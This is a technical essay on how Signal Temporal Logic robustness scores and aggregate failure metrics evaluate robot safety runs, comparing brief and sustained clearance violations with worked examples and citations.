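For the predicate d − 0.5 ≥ 0, a clearance of 0.7 m scores 0.2 and a clearance of 0.4 m scores −0.1, both in metres. "And" takes the lower of two scores because it fails as soon as its weaker part fails, while "or" takes the higher one. "Always" amounts to an "and" over every moment in its window and "eventually" to an "or", so they take the lowest and the highest score in the window. (In dense time a signal can approach a lowest value without ever reaching it, which is why many papers write inf and sup instead of min and max.)

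The score of an until clause is the highest score of any moment t′ in its window. For example, a rule might be "keep 0.5 m clear until you are within 0.2 m of the goal", with a 40-second deadline. At second 37 the robot is 0.1 m from the goal, and its lowest clearance so far is 0.6 m. Both margins are 0.1 m, so t′ = 37 scores 0.1. A second later the robot is 0.05 m from the goal but has passed a chair at 0.52 m, so t′ = 38 scores 0.02. If no other moment scores higher, the run scores 0.1.

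### Soundness and the perturbation guarantee

The score is sound, meaning that a run with a positive score satisfies the formula and a run with a negative score violates it. A score of zero can occur with either verdict. At a clearance of exactly 0.5 m, "d ≥ 0.5" is true and its negation is false, yet both score zero. Run C, in which the robot touches 0.5 m for one instant every second, satisfies the one-second recovery rule with a score of exactly zero. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfied, although they write their predicates as f(x) > 0, which is false when f(x) is zero. A lidar that rounds to whole centimetres will report exactly 0.50 m fairly often, so testers should state how they treat zero scores.

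If two recordings differ in every predicate value by at most δ at every moment, their scores also differ by at most δ, because flipping a sign or taking the lowest or highest of several numbers never increases the largest difference between the two recordings' values. So if every clearance value is wrong by up to 19 cm, a run that scores 0.2 m on a clearance rule still satisfies it, and a run that scores −0.2 m still violates it.

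Fainekos and Pappas define a signal's exact margin, its "robustness degree", as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. They prove that the recursive score never exceeds this degree in absolute value, so it is a cautious estimate. The two can differ greatly. For example, every run satisfies the formula "d ≥ 0.5 or d < 0.5", so the robustness degree is infinite, but at a steady 0.6 m the recursive score is only 0.1.

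With this guarantee, an engineer can use one run to determine the verdict for many others. If small changes in the starting position are known to alter the clearance by at most 5 cm at any moment, a run that scores 0.2 m shows that all runs starting nearby also meet the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas mention such a use for linear systems. Engineers usually can't establish such a bound for a black-box policy.

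The guarantee covers predicate values, which can change by more than the signals they are computed from. Under the braking rule d − v²/4 ≥ 0, a robot driving at 2 m/s with 1.1 m of clearance has a stopping distance of 1 m and scores 0.1. If the wheel encoders read 0.1 m/s too low and the true speed is 2.1 m/s, the stopping distance is 1.1025 m and the robot breaks the rule. A score of 0.1 therefore does not protect against a speed error of 0.1 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by scoring a predicate by the state's distance from the boundary of the region where the predicate holds. This requires deciding how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

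### Three seconds and thirty seconds

Suppose the clearance in runs A and B is 0.7 m whenever the robot is not too close. Under "always at least 0.5 m", both runs score −0.1, because the lowest clearance in each is 0.4 m. The one-second recovery rule, $\mathcal{G}_{[0,59]}\mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}(d \ge 0.5)$, gives them different scores. Run A scores 0.2 because its clearance reaches 0.7 m in every one-second window. Run B scores −0.1 because its clearance never exceeds 0.4 m between seconds 20 and 21.

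In run J, the robot stays at 0.4 m for 30 seconds, from second 20 to second 50. This run also scores −0.1, as does any run whose only violation is a stay at 0.4 m that outlasts the deadline. If one of run A's dips grew from a quarter of a second to 1.1 seconds, the score would drop from 0.2 to −0.1, and it would stay at −0.1 if the dip grew to half a minute. The formula separates brief violations from sustained ones, but the score does not measure how long a sustained violation lasts.

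The robustness score also measures the depth of a violation oddly, because "eventually" keeps only the best moment of each window. A robot that spends the minute 0.1 m from a wall, except for an instant every second when it backs off to 0.49 m, scores −0.01, which by this measure is a violation one tenth as deep as run B's.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint in their work on cumulative time limits, writing that the classical score does not distinguish a single glitch from more severe, repeated violations. This is compatible with the correct claim by Sakano and colleagues that a well-chosen formula gives different verdicts on brief and sustained violations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues are describing the scores of runs that receive the same verdict. Each score is a margin in metres and does not depend on duration or repetition. One dip to 0.4 m and twelve such dips score the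 same under "always", and so do three seconds and thirty seconds under the recovery rule.

Their own operator doesn't change this, because its score is still a margin of the formula inside it. Under a limit of 6 seconds per minute, a run with 7 seconds at 0.4 m and a run with 40 seconds at 0.4 m both score −0.1. The score is enough for a regulator who only wants to know which runs broke the rule. But a designer who ranks failed runs by score, or trains a policy to raise it, will see no improvement when a stay is shortened from 40 seconds to 7.

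She can address this without a new score by checking the same rule with deadlines of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Run B fails the first two and run J fails all four.

### Measuring the margin in seconds

Time robustness measures how far a run can shift in time, rather than how far its values can vary, before the verdict changes. According to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Donzé and Maler were the first to try to define it, but they did not analyse its properties or use it to design controllers.

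A simple version changes how predicates are scored but keeps the minimum and maximum rules. A predicate that is true at time t scores the number of seconds until it becomes false, and a false one scores minus the number of seconds until it becomes true. For "always at least 0.5 m", the result is minus the length of the longest excursion, which is −0.25 seconds for run A, −3 for run B and −30 for run J. A tester could log that length without using temporal logic. Under the one-second recovery rule, the result is the time to spare before the deadline, like the first number of the resilience score. It is 0.75 seconds for run A, −2 for run B and −29 for run J.

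This number orders the three runs as most people would, but it ignores depth. Three seconds at 0.49 m score the same as three seconds in contact with the obstacle. It also counts only the worst excursion, so one dip and twelve dips still score the same. The recovery rule's sensitivity to noise remains, since one stray reading of 0.5 m halfway through run B's excursion improves the score from −2 to −0.5.

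The literal definition, by shifts of the whole run, also gives a different number. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, define time robustness as how far a satisfying run can be shifted, earlier or later, and still satisfy the requirement. Shifting run A doesn't change the length of any dip, so if the robot is clear before and after the recording, run A satisfies the rule under every shift. Its margin is therefore infinite, and the recursive 0.75 is a cautious estimate of it. The estimate is more useful for a recovery rule, but for a rule tied to the clock, such as "be out of the lift by second 30", an engineer wants the literal shift, because sensing and computing delays do shift a robot's run.

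### Averaging over the whole window

Because the robustness score is computed with minimums and maximums, it depends on the signal's value at a single time point. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) calls this locality. For example, one false lidar reading of 0 m gives an otherwise perfect run a score of −0.5. The paper also describes masking, in which only the worst part of a formula contributes to the score. Both effects make it harder for a program to find a better controller by raising the score, since most changes to the run leave the score unchanged.

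They replace the minimum and maximum with averages, as they had already done for sampled signals in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). An "always" that fails scores the ordinary average of its negative values over the window, with positive values counted as zero. An "always" that holds scores a geometric average:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \ln\big(1+\rho(\varphi,t')\big)\,dt'\right) - 1.$$

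"Eventually" does the reverse, using the ordinary average when it holds and the geometric average when it fails. The sign always agrees with that of the classical score, so the new score is still sound. Mehdipour and colleagues also scale every signal to the range from −1 to 1. The comparison of the three runs below omits this scaling and keeps the scores in metres.

| Score | Run A: twelve dips of 0.25 s | Run B: 3 s too close | Run J: 30 s too close |
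|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 m, classical | −0.1 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m |
| Always 0.5 m, averaged | −0.005 m | −0.005 m | −0.05 m |
| Always 0.5 m, time | −0.25 s | −3 s | −30 s |
| Recovery within 1 s, classical | 0.2 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m |
| Recovery within 1 s, averaged | 0.19 m | −0.003 m | −0.05 m |
| Recovery within 1 s, time | 0.75 s | −2 s | −29 s |

Averaging the strict rule's score separates run J from run B but gives runs A and B the same score, −0.005. That score is the 5% of time each spent too close multiplied by a depth of 0.1 m, so the average is an aggregate statistic over a single run and misses the same differences as the share of time in violation. Averaging the recovery rule's score works better because the formula itself distinguishes A from B, and the average then grows with the length of the violation.

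Averaging loses the guarantee that a perturbation smaller than the score cannot break the rule. Suppose a robot that must keep 0.5 m of clearance keeps 0.7 m for 59 seconds of a minute and 0.51 m for one second. The classical score is 0.01 m, and a 2 cm error is enough to break the rule, but the averaged score is 0.197 m. Mehdipour and colleagues chose the geometric average for "always" because a single moment close to violation should weigh heavily. It has little effect in this example because adding 1 to each value before averaging flattens the differences, and the ordinary average would also be 0.197 m. They expect their score to provide a better margin against disturbances. A controller that maximises it may well achieve a better margin, but the score does not measure how large a disturbance the robot can tolerate.

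The averaged score also depends on how an engineer brackets the requirements. For example, three requirements that score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 get a combined score of 0.22 when joined in one step, 0.28 when joined as (first and second) and third, and 0.19 when joined as first and (second and third). The three formulas are logically equivalent, and the classical score is 0.1 for all of them.

Other remedies give up soundness itself. Some researchers replace the maximum with a smooth formula, so that a search program can follow its slope:

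$$\max(a_1,\dots,a_m) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\beta a_i}.$$

The smooth maximum of m readings can exceed the true maximum by up to (ln m)/β. With ten readings per second, a one-second window holds 11 readings. If all of them are −0.1, as in run B, and β is 10, the smooth maximum is about +0.14, which wrongly indicates a recovery in that window. A larger β reduces the error but makes the function less smooth. Mehdipour and colleagues report that two earlier averaged scores for sampled signals could also be positive on runs that violate the formula.

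Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe scores that add values instead of taking the maximum. A sum registers repetition, but it makes the score of "φ or φ" twice that of φ alone. Some of these methods also require the engineer to rewrite every formula so that "not" appears only in front of predicates.

### Errors in space and time together

A robot can be off course and late at once. Suppose a robot drives away from an automatic door at 1 m/s and is 2 m past it at second 10, when the door swings open. From then on it must keep at least 0.5 m away. It can be 1.5 m closer than planned and still obey the rule, or 1.5 seconds late. It cannot be both, and even 1 m and 1 second together would leave it in the doorway. The two margins trade off along a line:

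$$\Delta_X + 1\,\tfrac{\text{m}}{\text{s}}\cdot\Delta_T = 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

Schön and Lindemann call a pair of tolerances (Δ_X, Δ_T) admissible if the run satisfies the formula under every spatial error up to Δ_X combined with every time shift up to Δ_T. Their score is the Pareto set of admissible pairs, meaning those in which neither tolerance can grow without the other shrinking. For the robot at the door, this is the line above. Quoting the two separate scores, 1.5 m and 1.5 seconds, would suggest that the robot can tolerate both errors at once, which it can't. Schön and Lindemann credit an early form of the idea to Donzé and Maler, whose 2010 paper proposes fixing a spatial margin, computing the time margin that remains and repeating this for other values to get "a kind of Pareto curve".

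The exact set takes too much computation for most formulas, so Schön and Lindemann compute it for each predicate and combine the sets by rules that mirror the minimum and maximum. They prove that the result never overstates the tolerances. The predicates' sets still take a lot of computation, because each component of the signal can shift by a different amount, as happens when sensors have different delays. For a simulated F-16 with three position signals and shifts of up to 50 steps either way, there are about a million (101³) combinations at each time step. Computing the set for the rule that kept the jet out of a no-fly zone took 53 seconds on a laptop, although they checked only about 350 of the flight's 1,848 steps. Combining the three parts of the specification took a ten-thousandth of a second.

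The curve for the jet shows that the limiting requirement changes with the size of the time shift, which a single number would hide. Below 30 steps, the requirement to climb limits how much spatial error the flight can tolerate. From 30 steps on, the limit comes from the requirement to leave a threatened corridor in time. Another scored example is a recorded scene in which a car passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps onto the road, with a required distance of 1 m. There the trade-off is almost a straight line, as at the automatic door, but its slope did not match the relative speed of the car and pedestrian.

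However, the method does not help sort failed runs. If a run violates the formula, not even the pair (0, 0) is admissible, so runs B and J both get an empty set under the recovery rule. Donzé and Maler's procedure of fixing one margin and computing the other can still give useful information about these runs. Applied to "always", it gives a curve of the longest time below each distance, say 3 seconds below 0.5 m and half a second below 0.3 m, which a safety engineer can read directly.

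### Scores that do not compare

A score has the unit of its predicate. A clearance rule scores in metres and a contact rule in newtons, so the two scores cannot be compared directly. When one formula combines both rules, the choice of units can also determine which rule sets the score. Suppose a robot arm must keep 0.5 m away from people's heads and press with at most 140 newtons. It keeps 0.9 m away and presses with 135 newtons, so the margins are 0.4 and 5. The "and" takes the smaller margin, 0.4, which makes clearance look like the tighter requirement even though the force is within 4% of its limit. If distance is measured in centimetres, the margins are 40 and 5, and the force sets the score. The pass/fail verdict is the same in either unit.

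Mehdipour and colleagues' scaling to the range from −1 to 1 removes the units but makes the score depend on the range chosen for each quantity. If the distance sensor reaches 4 m and the force sensor 500 newtons, a clearance margin of 0.4 m scores 0.1 and a force margin of 5 newtons scores 0.01. If the distance sensor reaches 40 m, the same clearance margin scores only 0.01, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed. It is safer to divide each margin by a tolerance that matters for that requirement, such as the sensor's error, and to write the tolerance next to the formula.

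Even scores in the same unit can be misleading to compare when runs differ in length. The score of an "always" requirement over the entire run can fall but never rise as the run gets longer, so a robot that drives for ten minutes will tend to score lower than an equally safe one that drives for one minute.

Some signals have no margin, such as a robot's mode ("docked", "driving" or "manual") or whether an emergency button is pressed. The distance between two modes can be defined as 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, but Fainekos and Pappas' perturbation guarantee then becomes trivial, because any signal at a distance of less than 1 is the same signal. A common method is to score a true yes-or-no condition as plus infinity and a false one as minus infinity. The rule "in manual mode, drive at most 0.3 m/s" then sensibly takes its score only from the moments in manual mode. For a rule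 built entirely from such signals, such as "do not move until somebody has pressed start", the score is always plus or minus infinity and adds nothing to the true-or-false verdict.

### Scoring a run before it has ended

While a run is in progress, Deshmukh and colleagues compute the range in which its final score must lie. Where a formula needs a reading that has not arrived yet, they insert the lowest and highest values the signal can take. They then apply the minimum and maximum rules to both ends of the range.

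Suppose the lidar reports clearances from 0 to 4 m. Before run A starts, the final score for "always at least 0.5 m" can lie between −0.5 and 3.5. After the first reading of 0.7 m, the range is −0.5 to 0.2, since an "always" requirement cannot score higher than its worst moment so far. At second 4 the clearance drops to 0.4 m and the range becomes −0.5 to −0.1, so the run is certain to fail because the upper end is negative. The range also reproduces the conventions for short recordings. Under the weak view, a run is rejected only when the upper end is negative, and under the strong view, it is accepted only when the lower end is positive. The verdict is undecided while zero lies between the two ends.

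The alarm comes later for the recovery rule. In run B the range is still −0.5 to 0.2 at second 20.5, because the robot could still move away in time. The upper end turns negative at second 21, when the first one-second window without a safe moment ends.

The range can only narrow as readings arrive, so after a first violation it can fail to reflect later recoveries and violations. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) show this in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* with a car that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. The speed passes 10 at time 20, and by time 30 the upper end of the range has fallen to −5, where it remains. The car is back within the limit at time 35, then breaks it again from 40 to 45, but the monitor's output reflects neither the recovery nor the second violation. In run A, likewise, the upper end stays at −0.1 from second 4 on, despite eleven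 more dips and all the recoveries.

Earlier methods reset the monitor after each violation, which catches every episode but doesn't show when a violation is easing. Zhang and colleagues instead check at each moment whether the current readings are among the causes of a violation. For "always at least 0.5 m", these are the moments below 0.5 m, so the monitor would mark run A's twelve dips separately. A second version reports how far the current value is from becoming such a cause. They can recover the classical range from their output, and in their experiments the extra computing time was not significant.

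For the recovery rule alone, an engineer can get much the same from a backward-looking formula without the outer "always". The score of $\mathcal{O}_{[0,1]}(d \ge 0.5)$, "safe at some moment in the last second", is the highest clearance in the last second minus 0.5. In run B it is 0.2 until second 21, −0.1 until second 23, and 0.2 afterwards. The score stays below zero for as long as the robot overran its deadline, which is two seconds in run B and 29 in run J.

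## Aggregate failure rates: what they measure and what they discard

Under the one-second recovery rule, runs B and J get the same robustness score, although the robot stays too close for 3 seconds in run B and 30 seconds in run J. The share of time spent too close differs, at 5% for run B and 50% for run J. A simple statistic can therefore capture a difference that an STL score does not, so the common metrics are worth examining one at a time before accepting that STL captures more than they do.

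Most of them have the same structure. The tester reduces each run $x_i$ to a number $m(x_i)$ and then averages over N runs:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i)$$

Both steps can lose information. The choice of m determines what is kept from each run, and averaging hides the differences between runs.

### Five common metrics

The success rate sets m to 1 if the robot completed its task and to 0 otherwise. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which presents a method for training robots with a reward computed from video, gives a typical definition. A run counts as a success if the success condition holds at any time step, and each evaluation consists of about 20 runs in simulation or 10 on a physical robot. In STL terms, m is the verdict on $\mathcal{F}\,\text{goal}$, so this success rate is the fraction of runs in which the goal holds at least momentarily. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit required the goal to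 hold for one second, only 16 of one policy's 47 successes on a two-mug task passed.

The success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, and it applies to warehouse and surgical robots alike. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robot arms, calls binary success an incomplete measure, yet of all the metrics it compares, success rate varied most between policies relative to its average. That shows only that the success rates differ, since relative variation also grows when the average is low. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which scores how efficiently and steadily successful runs proceed, gives a better argument for reporting success rate. On a task in which a robot hands over a microphone, the policy DP had the most efficient successful runs but completed the task in only 44% of its attempts, against 98% for π0 and 100% for RDT. Ranking the three by the efficiency of their successful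 runs alone would put the least reliable policy first.

The share of runs with any violation is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{d_i(t) < 0.5 \text{ for some } t\},$$

which is one minus the satisfaction rate of the strict clearance rule. Its advantage is that nobody has to choose a recovery time and defend it. It also errs on the safe side. If no run contains a violation, no run contains a sustained one either. The drawback is that longer runs offer more chances for a violation, so the figure depends on how long the tester lets the robot drive.

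The share of time in violation adds up the seconds below 0.5 m and divides by the total length of the runs, where $T_i$ is the length of run i:

$$\frac{\sum_i \int_0^{T_i} \mathbb{1}\{d_i(t)<0.5\}\,dt}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Unlike the robustness score, the share of time spent too close improves whenever a designer shortens a period spent too close. The formula above pools all the runs, but some testers average each run's share instead. For a 10-second run spent entirely too close and a clean 90-second run, the pooled share is 10% and the average is 50%, so readers need to know which one a report uses.

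Constrained reinforcement learning uses a summed cost. The training program looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible while the expected sum of a separate cost stays within a budget b:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le b$$

Here $c(x_t,u_t)$ is the cost of taking action $u_t$ in state $x_t$, for example 1 if the robot is too close and 0 if it isn't. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count less. With this example cost and γ = 1, the sum is the number of steps in violation. The sum suits training because it splits into one term per step, so the learning algorithm can trace the total back to individual actions. The designer can tighten the budget without changing anything else.

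Finally, there are collisions per kilometre. If run i contains $K_i$ collisions over a distance $L_i$, the rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

The collision rate per kilometre is closer than any other metric here to the harm that people want to prevent. It needs no threshold, it doesn't depend on how a tester divides the driving into runs, and a regulator can compare it with the rate for human drivers. But collisions are rare, so a tester may need a great many kilometres to get a useful estimate. Testers therefore also count takeovers, when a human operator steps in. Takeovers are more frequent, but the count depends on the operator as well as the robot, since a nervous operator steps in sooner. A takeover also prevents testers from finding out whether the robot would have recovered.

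All these numbers support statistical inference, provided that the tester treats runs and not moments as the independent trials. The 600 readings in a one-minute run are not 600 trials, because neighbouring readings are nearly the same. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, show how general the inference can be. Their procedure compares two policies by any score that lies between 0 and 1 for each run. It starts with an evidence value of 1, runs each policy once, and multiplies the value by

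$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and the old policy and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the procedure sets from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does. Snyder and colleagues illustrate the weakness of success rates with a policy that completes 90% of a task and another that never moves. Both have a success rate of zero, so with success as the score the evidence stays at 1 forever. With the completed share as the score, each pair of runs at full stake multiplies the evidence by 1.9, and five such pairs take it past 20.

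On recorded evaluation data, the procedure needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. The same mathematics applies to STL verdicts, which are 0 or 1, and to the longest excursion in a run divided by the run's length. Support for statistical inference is therefore no reason to prefer traditional metrics to STL formulas.

### The criticism of success rate

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) criticise success rate as the dominant metric in robot learning, partly because papers often give a percentage without the number of runs, the starting conditions or a definition of success. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one a success. Starting conditions matter too. A shirt-folding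 policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions, but failed all 8 runs from the same positions after somebody reorganised the lab.

The percentage also hides how the robot succeeded or failed. One pancake-flipping policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It mostly failed at lifting the pancake afterwards. In another test, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray and succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar in all 20 runs, and failed when it left the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. A designer would repair these faults in different ways.

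Kress-Gazit and colleagues don't propose to drop success rate. They want testers to add a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, measures of smoothness, a statistical analysis, a description of typical failures, and STL formulas, which a program can evaluate without a human judge. Their own STL example shows why success rate has to stay. Six policies pushed a bowl across a table, and the robot was not supposed to touch the table while doing so:

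$$\mathcal{G}\,(\text{contact} > 100 \rightarrow z > 0.25)$$

The contact signal reads about 20 when the robot touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something, and z is the height of the robot's hand. Runs without contact satisfied the formula vacuously and scored about 80, because the contact signal could rise by 80 before the height requirement applied. Runs with contact scored around 0. The policy with the most scores near 80 was the one that most often missed the bowl entirely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues correctly interpreted the plot as two groups of runs. Comparing the policies by average score would have favored the policy that missed most often.

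Since then, several groups have built tools that report more than success, including RoboEval, PRM-as-a-Judge and Mensah and Kress-Gazit's SPECOLA. The plain success rate is still in ordinary use, as in *SOLE-R1*. However, none of the 2024 examples concerns the length of a violation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show that one choice of m discards too much, and most of their remedies are other choices of m, including some STL formulas.

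### The argument from duration

Sakano and colleagues make the more specific claim that aggregate metrics cannot tell brief violations from sustained ones. The reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

1. How dangerous a run is depends on how long its violations last and on the order of events.
2. Share of time, mean clearance and undiscounted cost stay the same if somebody shuffles the moments of a run, and "any violation" is the same for a short violation as for a long one.
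3. These metrics therefore cannot separate run A from run B, whereas a recovery formula can.

### When a long violation is worse than several short ones

Whether run B is more dangerous than run A depends on how the risk develops during an excursion. Let λ(t) be the risk of harm per second at time t. The probability that harm occurs at some point in the run is then

$$P = 1 - \exp\Big(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\Big).$$

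Suppose the risk depends only on the current clearance, and is 1% per second at 0.4 m and zero at 0.7 m. Both runs spend three seconds at 0.4 m, so the probability of harm is about 3% in each. Under this assumption, total time too close is the right measure of risk, and a recovery rule that fails run B and passes run A treats two equally dangerous runs differently.

Now suppose the risk grows in proportion to the time since the excursion began, with a constant k. An excursion of length ℓ then adds kℓ²/2 to the integral. Run A's twelve dips add 0.375k and run B's stay adds 4.5k, twelve times as much. A robot that blocks a fire exit poses this kind of risk, since blocking it for a quarter of a second delays nobody but half a minute may trap people. Clamping does too, because longer pressure does more harm to a hand.

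The risk can also be greatest at the start. A robot that suddenly comes close may startle someone into stumbling, and once the person has noticed it the danger is mostly over. In that case run A is worse, because it contains twelve starts instead of one. Whether duration matters therefore depends on the hazard, and anyone writing a recovery rule needs some evidence that it does.

A collision at speed causes harm immediately, so counting collisions loses nothing by ignoring duration, though it does leave out how hard the impact was. The plain recovery rule passes run E, in which the robot hits the obstacle and retreats, even though backing away within half a second does not undo a broken wrist. Sakano and colleagues' distinction applies to limits that serve as a warning, such as a minimum clearance, rather than to the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

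Counting events discards their order, which matters most in rules about sequences. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks robots in simulated kitchens against temporal formulas. One formula forbids the robot from touching clean things after raw food until it has sanitised. A robot that touches a clean bowl and then raw chicken follows this rule, but one that touches the chicken first and doesn't sanitise contaminates the bowl. Each run contains one contact with chicken and one with a bowl, so counting contacts cannot distinguish them. Of the hazards tested, contamination was also the one that lasted, while most other violations ended almost immediately.

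A long excursion can also be informative when it isn't more dangerous. If the risk per second is constant, runs A and B were equally dangerous. But in run B the policy didn't react for three seconds, and nothing in the recording shows that it would have reacted within ten. The regulator also cares about future runs, and the length of the longest excursion may be a warning about those even when the total excursion time is small.

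### Shuffling the moments of a run

The premise about reordering is a piece of mathematics, and for the metrics it names it is correct. Take a recording of run A, cut out the twelve dips and paste them together at second 20. The result is run B, provided that the clearance is 0.4 m in every dip and 0.7 m otherwise. Any metric of the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h(d_t),$$

where n is the number of readings and h is any function of a single reading, has the same value before and after the cutting, because addition doesn't depend on order. The share of time in violation is the case where h is 1 below 0.5 m and 0 otherwise. The mean clearance is the case where h returns the reading itself. An undiscounted cost that depends on the current clearance has the same form without the division.

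The result applies to the lowest clearance, the median and the fifth percentile as well as to averages, because they all come from the histogram of readings, which records how often each value occurred but not when. Any number that a tester can compute from the histogram is the same for runs A and B. Two real runs with smooth dips can also have the same histogram, so the argument doesn't depend on the spliced recording, in which the clearance jumps in a way a real robot couldn't reproduce.

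The table compares runs A, B and J for a robot that takes 20 readings per second.

| Statistic | Run A: twelve dips of 0.25 s | Run B: 3 s too close | Run J: 30 s too close | Changes if the moments are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Share of time too close | 5% | 5% | 50% | no |
| Mean clearance | 0.685 m | 0.685 m | 0.55 m | no |
| Summed cost, γ = 1 | 60 | 60 | 600 | no |
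| Summed cost, γ = 0.99 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | yes |
| Number of excursions | 12 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Longest excursion | 0.25 s | 3 s | 30 s | yes |
| Cost after 2 s too close, γ = 1 | 0 | 20 | 560 | yes |

The "any violation" measure ignores duration and is the same for all three runs. The share of time in violation accounts for duration and is ten times as high for run J as for run B. However, it discards how that time is divided into excursions.

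Discounting makes the summed cost depend on order, but the discounted sum mainly measures how early the violations occur, which is seldom what a safety engineer wants to know. Run A has the highest discounted cost, even higher than run J, because its first dip comes at second 4 and the long stays start at second 20. If run B's stay started at second 2, its cost would rise from 0.8 to about 30.

The last row of the table avoids this problem while still summing costs over steps. Its cost is 1 only when the robot has been too close throughout the last two seconds, so the same clearance can have a cost of 0 or 1 depending on what came before. Computing this cost requires a timer that restarts at each safe reading. Huang and colleagues write that accumulated costs have a limited ability to express dependencies across several stages of a task. This holds for costs that depend only on the current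 state. If the designer adds a timer, or a flag for "has touched raw food", to the state, a sum over steps can also capture duration and order. The timer and the flag act as monitors for backward-looking formulas. In the last row, the formula is $\mathcal{O}_{[0,2]}(d \ge 0.5)$, and the cost is 1 whenever it is false.

### Statistics that register duration

Two aggregate metrics, the number of excursions and the length of the longest one, distinguish runs A and B without temporal logic. The share of time spent in excursions is also enough if the tester reports the number of excursions with it, since dividing the total excursion time by that number gives the average length of an excursion.

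Traffic researchers had duration measures before STL existed. Their starting point is the time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1971. It is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers often recorded only the lowest value in an encounter, which says nothing about how long the danger lasted. Minderhoud and Bovy (2001), in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment*, proposed two measures that use the whole path of each vehicle over a stretch of road. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), a review, describes them as the time-exposed and the time-integrated time to collision, or TET and TIT:

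$$\text{TET} = \sum_t \delta(t)\,\tau, \qquad \text{TIT} = \sum_t \delta(t)\,\big[\text{TTC}^* - \text{TTC}(t)\big]\,\tau$$

TTC(t) is the time to collision at time t, TTC\* is a threshold, δ(t) is 1 when TTC(t) is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and τ is the length of a time step. TET is the total time TTC is below the threshold, and TIT also weights each moment by how far below the threshold TTC is. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds, and a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and stops abruptly 1 m from it. TTC drops below the threshold when the robot is 2 m away, so TET is 1 second. TTC falls evenly from 2 seconds to 1 during that time, so it is below the threshold by half a second on average, and TIT is 0.5 s².

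Minderhoud and Bovy applied the measures to cruise control systems that keep a car's distance from the one ahead, and found that some designs were more safety-critical than driving without such a system. So a sum over moments can reveal a danger that matters to a regulator.

However, TET and TIT are still sums over moments, so shuffling the moments of a run doesn't change them. The corresponding measures for clearance are the time below 0.5 m and the shortfall added up over that time, which are 3 seconds and 0.3 metre-seconds in both run A and run B. Neither measure captures the length of each excursion. Traffic researchers partly avoid this problem by computing TET for each encounter between two road users. If run A's dips happened at twelve different obstacles, the twelve values would be 0.25 seconds each, compared with a single value of 3 seconds in run B. If all twelve dips happened at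 the same obstacle, they would add up to 3 seconds, the same as in run B.

Time to collision can also miss the risk when a robot lingers near an obstacle. In run B, the robot stands 0.4 m from an obstacle with a closing speed of zero, so the time to collision is infinite and TET is 0. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) describes a related weakness for cars. Time to collision works well when one car follows another, but it is often infinite at intersections, because a simple prediction of two crossing paths rarely puts both cars in the same place at the same instant. The paper recommends combining several measures at intersections.

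Huang and colleagues report two ratios, V/N and U/N, that come closer to distinguishing brief violations from long ones. For each safety rule, N is the number of events that trigger it, such as the start of a grasp, V is the number of resulting violations, and U is the number of time steps in violation, all counted over all runs. V/N rises when the robot violates the rule more often per trigger, and U/N also rises when the violations last longer. Dividing U/N by V/N gives U/V, the average length of a violation, which for the strict clearance rule is 0.25 seconds in run A and 3 seconds in run B. Dividing by N also prevents a cautious policy from looking safe merely because it attempts little. V/N is not a probability, because one trigger can lead to several violations, and for contamination it was above 1.

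V and U cannot be obtained from a single verdict on each run, or from an ordinary monitor, whose output stops changing after the first violation. Each rule therefore has a matching formula that describes recovery, and the monitor restarts once that formula holds. Temporal logic defines the events, and simple arithmetic on these events then gives the rates.

### What a formula adds to a statistic

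A satisfaction rate, such as "97% of runs recovered within two seconds", is an aggregate metric with an STL verdict as m, and it separates runs A and B because m does. The contrast that Sakano and colleagues draw between STL and aggregate metrics is therefore misplaced. The real difference is whether a metric depends on the length of each excursion.

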